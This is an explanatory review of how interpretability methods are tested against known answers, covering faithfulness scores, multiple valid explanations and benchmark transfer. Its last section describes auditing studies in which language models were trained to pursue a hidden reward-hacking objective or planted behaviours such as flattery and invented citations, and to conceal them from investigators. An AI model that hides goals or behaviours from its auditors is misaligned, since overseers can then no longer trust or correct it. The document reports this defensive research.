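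*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Averaging the scores of several methods worked well, as did discarding connections whose effect changes sign from one sample of the data to another. There was no clear winner, partly because different entries did best on the two summaries of f. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the entry that discarded unstable connections beat integrated gradients at the inputs on the average of f (1.22 to 1.05) but had a much larger distance from 1 (0.45 to 0.14).

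None of the eight entries has a result for the known circuit, so the competition measured progress only on faithfulness.

A fourth team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised its average score for the continent variable in Llama from 75% to 83% or 84%, depending on the version. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method that is flexible enough can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't have. Testing the method on a model with known variables could show whether this had happened.

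### Two circuits of the same size

Geng and colleagues made the direct comparison that MIB lacks. They used ten InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, and four tasks in ordinary trained transformers, for which earlier researchers had published circuits. The tasks were choosing the right name, naming a later year, completing Python documentation and forming an acronym.

The experiment didn't need a search method:

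1. Start with the known or published circuit.
2. Remove some of its parts at random and add the same number from outside, so that the size stays the same. (The parts are connections, or whole heads in the acronym task.) The edits range from one part to three quarters of the circuit.
3. Compute the faithfulness of each edited circuit on 100 prompts.
4. On 100 new prompts, measure how often each circuit gives the same answer as the whole model. This is the yardstick for which circuit is better.
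5. Compare the circuits in pairs, and count an error whenever the worse one has the higher faithfulness score.

Step 4 always uses resampling, which means that everything outside the circuit takes its values from other prompts. (For the year task, the yardstick is whether the predicted year is late enough.) Step 3 uses resampling, averages or zeros. The table gives the error rates for pairs of edited circuits, from the lowest task to the highest:

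| Ablation in the faithfulness score | InterpBench tasks | Language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7–16.3% | 4.4–7.8% |
| Average | 1.1–21.6% | 6.2–24.7% |
| Zero | 8.4–70.2% | 18.6–53.4% |

The score picks the right circuit much more often than chance (about half the time) under resampling, but it can do worse than chance under zero ablation.

The most extreme result comes from InterpBench task 93 under zero ablation, where edited circuits were compared with the known one. The worse circuit scored higher in 129 of 180 comparisons (71.7%), and the higher-scoring circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. All 30 circuits missing three quarters of the known circuit's connections scored above it, although they matched the model on only about 11% of answers, compared with 99.9% for the known circuit.

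Under resampling, the known circuits did much better. Across the ten InterpBench tasks, the score and the yardstick disagreed in 50 of 1,769 comparisons between a known circuit and an edited one, and none of those disagreements meant a loss of 5 points or more. Between pairs of edited circuits, 1,138 of the 4,787 disagreements meant a loss that large. So the score can rank a known circuit correctly and still be badly wrong about which of two edited circuits is better, which is the choice a researcher may face on an ordinary model.

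Changing the scoring formula didn't help much. Geng and colleagues also tried two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers. Under resampling, these scores were wrong for 6.1% and 5.2% of all pairs of edited circuits, compared with 3.7% for KL divergence.

### Choosing among the outputs of real methods

Randomly damaged circuits are not what a search method normally returns, so Geng and colleagues also ran four methods 30 times on each task. All the resulting circuits had the same size as the known or published one. On the four language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling favoured the worse of two circuits from the same method at these rates:

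- **Edge-level subnetwork probing:** 13.2%
- **Attribution patching:** 15.9%
- **ACDC:** 20.6%
- **Attribution patching with integrated gradients:** 24.4%

The errors were frequent but mostly small. Half of them meant a loss of 0.67 points or less, and only 36 of 959 meant a loss of 5 points or more. Each task used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values per prompt, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs are close to ties, and the yardstick itself may have ranked them wrongly.

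Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion, the change in a circuit's inputs when everything around it is ablated. To test this, they selected 100 errors that occurred on both sets of prompts and involved a loss of at least half a point. For each error, they left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals the circuits would receive in the whole model. They tried up to 50 choices of signals on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

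This is good evidence that a few outside signals can determine which circuit looks more faithful, but weaker evidence that distortion caused the errors. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and with 50 attempts per case, a similar search might overturn many correct rankings too. The restored signals also come from the whole model, so they may carry information that the circuit cannot compute.

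### Is the yardstick right?

The score measures whether a circuit gives the same answers as the model, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can do so without being the mechanism the model uses. This limitation applies even to their InterpBench results, where the correct circuit is known, because they still compared circuits by their answers rather than by whether they matched the known circuit.

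The circuit that best matches the model's answers is often not the known circuit. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by attribution patching with integrated gradients matched the model's answers more often, on average, than the known circuit did. On task 2, the found circuits matched 100% of the answers and the known circuit matched 97.8%, but the faithfulness score under zero ablation ranked the known circuit above all 30 found circuits. Because the study judges the score by agreement with the model's answers, it counts these 30 rankings as errors, even though the score picked the known circuit each time.

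Those 30 circuits are not necessarily wrong either. To run InterpBench's circuits in their own software, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in the answer key, which expanded the circuit for task 2 from 14 connections to 177. Another circuit of that size could contain all 14 original connections, along with extra ones that are more useful. Because of this expansion, an edited circuit may also have lost only connections that were never in the original key.

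The yardstick also counts only the top answer, while faithfulness compares all the probabilities. Suppose the whole model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%. Circuit A gives them 45% and 55%, and circuit B gives them 95% and 5%. A scores higher on faithfulness (−0.02 against −0.69), but its top answer is "John", so B does better on the yardstick. The faithfulness score is hard to call wrong here, since A's probabilities are much closer to the model's. Geng and colleagues mention that such cases can arise, but the error rates include them.

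Finally, the yardstick depends on resampling being the right kind of ablation. InterpBench's models learned their circuits through the same kind of swap, so those circuits were likely to score well under resampling. Zero ablation also removes any constant signals that the models may need from outside the circuit. The high error rates under zero ablation may therefore partly reflect disagreement between the two kinds of ablation, since resampling was chosen in advance as the standard.

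The result for task 93 withstands most of these objections. The circuits that scored above the known one included 30 that kept only a quarter of its connections and got almost nothing right, so they are wrong by both the answer key and the yardstick. This result is a strong reason not to trust zero ablation on models like these. The error rates under resampling depend much more on accepting the yardstick.

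### When two circuits look alike

Researchers also compare circuits with each other, for example to see whether two models solve a task in the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs for the proof checker Lean. They knew the rules behind every proof, but not the circuits that training produced.

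One test compared an ordinary model with one in which training had held 75% of the weights at zero. It listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, which is what two lists of ten that share eight heads would give. By this measure, the models seem to share most of a circuit.

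However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the program had broken ties by the order in which it listed the heads. That order was the same for both models, so the same heads tended to be selected in each. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. In a separate analysis of individual weights, with no ties at the cutoff, the overlap of heads was 0.006, about what chance would produce.

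Different ways of extracting a circuit did agree on which training conditions led to larger circuits. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, Sheng and Fu also removed the components that appeared in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in those for the single rules involved. Accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. Sheng and Fu recommend that anyone reporting a circuit also state the extraction method, the tie-breaking rule, and the overlap expected by chance.

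## Can more than one explanation of the same model be correct?

An answer key lists one explanation as correct, so a method that returns a different one is scored lower. This is fair only if the different explanation is wrong. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues apply the term to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) and ask whether the usual tests accept only one explanation or several. They count two explanations as conflicting only if both describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

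### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Here are two formulas for it:

- **Not both:** (A or B) and not (A and B)
- **Only one:** (A and not B) or (B and not A)

With 1 for true and 0 for false, they work out as follows:

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | "Not both" answer | A and not B | B and not A | "Only one" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
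| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same answers on all four possible inputs, so someone who sees only a network's outputs cannot tell which formula it uses, or whether it uses either.

Networks trained on the same task can differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks trained to track whether a sequence has contained an odd number of 1s so far, which is repeated XOR. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Small changes in the training settings or starting weights led to quite different algorithms,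 and some networks ran several side by side. Two explanations of such a network can both be correct, though incomplete, if each describes a different algorithm.

Access to the internals should help tell the two XOR formulas apart, because they respond differently to swaps. Suppose the base input is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). In the "not both" formula, copying the value of "A or B" from the source changes it from 0 to 1, and the output becomes true. In the "only one" formula, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so swapping them changes nothing. But to run this test on a network, a researcher has to decide which neurons stand for "A or B" and which activations count as true.

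### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

The circuit-first search tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fits its activations. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

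The algorithm-first search started from a formula and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the formula's intermediate values under every swap. It tested only two formulas but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The many labellings of a single circuit have at least two sources, which can be seen in a circuit from another network of the same size. One neuron in its first hidden layer has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when one input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. A logic gate has only two values, so labelling the neuron as a gate means choosing a cutoff. With a cutoff of −0.003, the neuron computes "not both", and with a cutoff of 0.321, it computes "neither". Another neuron in that layer allows the same choice. Of the circuit's 24 labellings, 12 call one neuron "not both" and the other "neither", and the remaining 12 swap these labels.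 The labellings conflict because they force each neuron's activation into two values. The description "the activation falls as more inputs are 1" is true of both neurons and is compatible with both labels.

The other source of multiple explanations is combinations of values that never occur. In one labelling of this circuit, one neuron in the second hidden layer signals that the inputs are equal, and another signals that they are not both 1. The output neuron could then be computing either "not equal" or "not equal, and not both 1". The two formulas always give the same answer, because unequal inputs are never both 1. Forcing the "not both 1" neuron to 0 would distinguish them, because the output would stay the same under the first formula but always be "false" under the second. At least one formula would fail this test, but the check that Méloux and colleagues applied accepts both.

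The total of 45,543 therefore partly reflects how lenient the tests are. The circuit test, for example, checks only whether a circuit works alone, not whether the deleted neurons did anything in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require a causal justification for leaving a component out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed swap tests.

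As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it had less spare capacity.

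Nobody can search a whole language model this way, but in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched small parts of three models that each had between one and two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to that of the first step ("France" instead of "Paris"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff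 between weak and strong preference after seeing some of the results.

These subsets could reflect one mechanism with interchangeable neurons rather than rival explanations. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if five small pushes towards "France" are enough, many different groups of five will work.

Evidence on whole circuits is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search program found different circuits when the inputs varied but the task stayed the same. These circuits could replace one another, so they might share one explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. If so, they cannot all be full accounts of the same mechanism.

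### When the mapping does the work

The simplest way to locate a variable in a network is to pick some neurons. A more flexible way is to convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, swap some of those numbers, and convert the list back. Distributed alignment search, the method that did best in MIB's tests with variables, uses a rotation as the conversion, so each variable corresponds to one or more directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what would happen if researchers allowed any reversible conversion.

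They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network's neurons can be divided into groups that follow the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

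If these hold, some conversion exists under which the network passes every swap test that uses values from real inputs.

The conversion can work like a huge lookup table. By the second assumption, the activations identify exactly which input the network received. After a swap, the converted list combines parts from two inputs, and generally no single input produces that combination. The table can therefore convert it back into any activations, and by the third assumption, some activations lead to the answer the algorithm requires. Depending on the table, an XOR network could respond to swaps like the "not both" formula or like the "only one" formula.

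The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second one if their activations are computed exactly, though real computers round them.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the right conversion, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. One task was to decide whether two pairs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items. With rotations, a trained network matched the expected algorithm well in its early layers but much less well in the third. With a flexible conversion, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the network kept the variables. Even a network with random weights passed more than 80% of the swap tests. But for another algorithm, which copies the first item and computes the answer from it, the pass rate stayed near 50% with every conversion.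 Sutter and colleagues think their conversion was too small for that algorithm.

They also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task studied in GPT-2 small. Only the larger models learned to choose the right name, but flexible conversions matched the algorithm to all of them. The match was perfect when the weights were still random. An untrained model cannot have an algorithm for choosing names, so the conversion must have supplied it.

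The match was poor when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the conversion's training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches, but it may not expose all of them, since the conversions did work on new examples with familiar names.

### What the builder of a model knows

The program used to compile a transformer is a true description of its weights, but other descriptions may also be true. Take `frac_prevs`, which computes the running fraction of "x". According to the program, the first MLP layer computes "the token is x". Because the model's vocabulary has only four letters (a, b, c and x), "the token is a letter other than a, b or c" is equally accurate. A grader who compared a method's answer with the program's wording could mark the second description wrong.

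Correct descriptions can also differ in how much detail they give. "The model averages marks over all positions so far" is true of the attention head in `frac_prevs`, and so is a longer account of the scores and weights that produce the average. Sheng and Fu extracted compact circuits from their proof models, as well as wider graphs that added the components passing information into and out of a circuit. Both versions are correct, but a method that returned one would score lower if the answer key contained the other.

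Still, not every alternative explanation is acceptable. One of the two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b" uses a single joint rule, so an explanation describing two separate checks would be wrong for the model compiled from it.

The builder mainly knows which program someone wrote and how it became weights. For a compiled model, this guarantees that at least one accurate explanation exists. It also fixes where each variable is, because the compiler labels the dimensions. These labels are valuable because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. But the model's history cannot show whether another explanation is false, because that depends on the weights.

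A model's history is weaker evidence when training is involved, because training can make the answer key wrong, as it did for the compressed Tracr model. When a method disagrees with the key, the builder should therefore run an experiment. If the method leaves out a component listed in the key, the builder can swap or ablate that component and see whether the output changes. Automatic scoring skips this step and counts the disagreement as an error.

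### Restricting the mapping

One way to reduce the number of acceptable explanations is to allow only simple conversions, usually linear ones such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear conversions came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance. A good test should behave this way, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Linear conversions also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that even linear conversions can add something to what the model computes.

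This restriction makes the test miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences do this, but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. If pretrained language models generally don't store variables this way, the test will miss little in them. The restriction still assumes part of the answer to the question under study, which is how networks represent information.

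Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* to show that linear conversions can also find variables that a model doesn't use. A language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and one direction in its activations controls the verb. Suppose that −1 gives "is" and 1 gives "are". Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender, with −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

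A rotation can define a variable along the diagonal between the gender neuron and the verb direction. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises both values by 3, which is half the difference between the sentences' gender values. The verb direction goes from −1 to 2, and the verb becomes "are". The swap test then suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women, which it never does.

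Sutter and colleagues found real examples of this problem in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear conversions only slightly more flexible than rotations. So passing the swap tests is not enough to show that an explanation is correct, even when the conversions must be linear.

### Accepting equivalent explanations

A grader could instead give full marks to any explanation equivalent to the key, but would need to define "equivalent". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. They tested the idea on a task with a known answer. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once.

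Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They used training like InterpBench's to make 100 variants of each compiled model, then measured whether similarity between the models' activations could distinguish the variants of one program from those of another. On their scale, 1 means the variants can't be distinguished and 0 means they always can. Variants of the same program scored high. The average was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

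The measure doesn't require anyone to explain the models, but a value of 0.43 doesn't settle whether two models use the same method. Sorting upwards and sorting downwards count as the same method if "sort, then check" is a detailed enough description, but not if the description must include the direction. Sun and Toneva conclude that equivalence must be defined relative to a chosen level of detail, because a definition without one leads to absurd results. A benchmark that accepts equivalent answers must therefore state its level of detail in advance. If that level is too coarse, "it computes XOR" would be a correct explanation of every XOR network.

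### Preferring the shortest explanation

Choosing the simplest explanation does not always settle which one is correct, because what counts as simplest depends on the vocabulary used to write the explanations. Using only AND, OR and NOT, the "not both" formula needs four gates and the "only one" formula needs five. If "this but not that" counts as a single gate, each needs three. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. The shortest description can also be wrong, as when a sparse autoencoder merges "animal" and "dog" because that takes fewer active latents.

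The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a more precise version of this standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. To explain one, ARC tries to deduce its accuracy from its weights instead of running it on examples. It then adds up how surprising the explanation is, in bits. A check that had an even chance of failing adds one bit, and the total also includes any surprise left over in the real accuracy. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

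The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail has 10 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits to check the signs of the parameters and the sizes of some of them
- 4 bits to check which of two coefficients is larger in four regions of the input
- 22 bits to check that the coefficients are almost equal in two other regions

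ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard. ARC has "more-or-less" understood a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC identified what several of its neurons compute and used the idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99%. However, most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one, so the handmade network's algorithm does not explain the trained network, even though it performs the task well.

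This standard is very demanding, but several explanations could still meet it, because it sets a limit on length and more than one could be short enough. Even for the network with 32 parameters, ARC gives two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different approximate symmetries in the weights.

### Judging explanations by their use

People who need an explanation for a particular purpose may not care whether it is the only one. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and regard it as a reasonable option to take a pragmatic view and accept an explanation if it helps people predict or control the model. When critics said that the swaps in distributed alignment search could activate normally dormant pathways, the method's defenders similarly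 replied that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now judges its progress by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the safety problems it wants to solve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail.

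Proxy tasks don't require a known correct explanation, since a method either helps with the task or doesn't. But they can reward the wrong work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the surviving research will be whatever beats simpler methods on the chosen measure, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have foreseen the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's. A false explanation can also be useful, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights.

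ARC also judges an estimate deduced from a network's weights by whether it is more accurate than one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. It now relies on this test more than on counting bits. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success at estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, which random testing could easily miss. Such an estimate could be accurate without giving people an explanation they can read, and ARC says its approach is perhaps not "interpretability".

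Two explanations can be equally good for one purpose but not for another. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can describe its output neuron as "not equal" or as "not equal, and not both 1", but an engineer who wants to remove the "not both 1" neuron needs to know which description is right.

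## Do results on built models hold for ordinary ones?

Researchers test interpretability methods on built models because they want to use those methods on ordinary models. The Tracr and InterpBench papers both state how far results are likely to carry over.

### The minimum bar and the worst case

Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on Tracr's compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", since a method may succeed only because these models are tidy and fit the way researchers already think about transformers.

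Gupta and colleagues make a stronger claim, about failure. They call InterpBench a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that cannot find the circuits there will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. (The name is confusing, since the models are supposed to be the easy case.)

This argument works only if the built models are easier in every way that matters to the method. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. Sparse autoencoders, for example, try to separate features that share dimensions. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because models with so few features would have revealed little about the method. A sparse autoencoder that did badly on such a model might still work on a language model.

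A built model can also have an oddity that ordinary models lack. Plain attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did badly on InterpBench, where the gradients were unusually small. But Mueller and colleagues also used it to find circuits for the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, and those circuits' average distance from the whole model's behaviour was 0.01. A perfect score is 0, and a random ranking of connections got 0.74. This result is evidence against ruling out a method because it fails on InterpBench. It doesn't prove that the circuits were right, since faithfulness scores like this one can mislead.

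### How much should one test change anyone's mind?

An example with invented numbers shows the assumptions behind the two claims. Suppose there are 100 new methods, 50 of which would work on ordinary language models. The table shows three possible results of testing all 100 on built models.

| Invented test | Working methods that pass | Other methods that pass | Chance that a method works if it passes | Chance that it works if it fails |
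|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with no oddities | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 62% | 9% |
| Easy, with an oddity that trips some working methods | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 54% | 43% |
| Demanding, with no oddities | 48 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 91% | 4% |

The easy test with no oddities is what people usually mean by a minimum bar, because failing it changes a method's chance of working more than passing it does. Before the test, each method had a 50% chance of working. Of the 78 methods that pass, 48 work, so a pass raises the chance only to 62%. Of the 22 that fail, only 2 work, so a failure lowers it to 9%.

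In the second row, the oddity mostly makes failures less informative. Now 15 working methods fail the test along with 20 that don't work, so a method that fails still has a 43% chance of being one that works. In making their claim, Gupta and colleagues in effect assume that no working method ever fails. If the built models had nothing in common with ordinary ones, the same share of working and non-working methods would pass, and a method's chance of working would stay at 50% whatever its result.

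In general, the odds that a method works are multiplied by

(share of working methods with that result) / (share of other methods with that result)

For a failure on the easy test with no oddities, this is (2/50) / (20/50), or one tenth.

Nobody knows these shares for a real test. Measuring them would require knowing which methods work on ordinary models, which can't be known without the missing ground truth. Researchers can only estimate them roughly, from how built models differ from ordinary ones and whether methods rank similarly on both.

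### Where the models differ

InterpBench's model for the name task has 6 layers, 4 heads per layer, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. That is small enough for a researcher to replace every connection in turn and record the effect. Mueller and colleagues did not do this for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B because it would have taken too long. A method can therefore pass on a small model but be too slow to use on a large one.

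Each InterpBench model also performs a single task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. In a language model, a method has to separate the circuit for one task from everything else the model is doing, and a one-task model hardly tests this. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that contain many circuits.

Built models also differ from ordinary ones in redundancy. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which strict training discourages in built models. A method that removes one connection at a time may do well on the built model but miss both the main route and the backup in GPT-2 small, where removing either one alone may barely change the output.

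These three differences make built models easier to interpret, so they mainly weaken the evidence from a pass. The lack of superposition can weaken the evidence from either a pass or a failure, because it makes features easier to read but also removes the problem that sparse autoencoders are designed to solve.

Developers can also adjust a method until it does well on a benchmark, which makes passing it even less informative. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, keeps some test data private to limit this. Its private version of the name task uses names and objects absent from the public data. This guards against methods tuned to particular sentences, but developers can still tune a method to the models, which are public.

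### Do methods rank the same way?

The table compares methods' scores on MIB's one built model with their results on two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | Llama, name task (0 is best) | Llama, harder science questions (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, at each layer | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
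| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, at the inputs | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, whole components | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

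The ranking on the built model has a correlation of about 0.6 with each of the Llama rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the agreement comes from the large gap between the top four methods and the weaker ones. Among the top four, the ranking on the built model is a poor predictor of the Llama rankings. The method that scored best on the built model came fourth on the science questions, and information flow routes, which tied for fourth on the built model, did worse than random on both Llama tasks.

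This is only one built model, and the columns use different measures.

Explanation methods for graph neural networks, which take inputs such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds, can be checked against known answers on both synthetic and real data. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) generated random graphs with small shapes planted in them and labelled each point by the number of shapes nearby. They scored eight methods by how much of the planted answer they recovered, with a penalty for including anything else. SubgraphX, which looks for the part of the graph that matters most, scored 0.32 on the main set of graphs, compared with 0.22 for the next best method and 0.15 for a random choice. But Chaszczewicz reports that gradient-based methods did better than SubgraphX on three real datasets.

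The answer keys for real molecules come from chemistry. In one dataset, a carbon ring with certain nitrogen groups explains why a molecule causes mutations. Such a key describes what predicts the label, but the network may use something else.

Chaszczewicz also found that rankings differ between real datasets. One comparison on real data clearly favoured SubgraphX, while another, on ten real datasets, favoured plain gradients. In a third study, which used only synthetic data, the best method changed with the dataset, and results depended heavily on the network's design. So when a ranking fails to carry over from built models to ordinary ones, artificial data may not be the reason, because the ranking might not have carried over between ordinary models either.

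### Hidden behaviours in full-size language models

Another way to close the gap is to plant something in a full-size language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in ways the trainers did not intend. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

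People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers therefore began using language model agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in one of two ways:

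- **Transcripts:** they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations.
- **Documents:** they trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models readily disclosed their planted behaviours when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them to conceal them. The milder training used conversations rewritten to remove the disclosures, and the stronger training also used the original disclosures as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

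The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
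| Text completion (the model continues raw text outside the chat format), with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the agent chooses how the model's answer begins), with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Generated prompts" are varied inputs that a second language model wrote so the agent did not have to. None of the three best tools examines the model's internals.

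Five tools read or changed the models' activations: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activations from a middle layer into words), activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations), and two kinds of steering, which add a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same concealment training. On models with the tougher training, the agent did about 4 points worse with them than with chat alone.

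The sparse autoencoder helped the agent identify one model's scepticism of AI regulation. The agent did so in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, after features related to AI governance led it to ask about particular laws. However, this was one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing their tools, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals.

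### What the key leaves out

The answer key in AuditBench records a model's behaviour, for example that it favours Russia, but not which heads, features or weights cause that behaviour. An investigator can therefore get full marks without explaining how the model works, and nobody can use the key to check such an explanation. The test measures whether a tool provides useful clues.

Some tools may also have detected the training data rather than the behaviour. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, with 86.6% success under the milder concealment training, probably because those models readily produce similar text. An ordinary model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from varied data would not have been trained on such documents.

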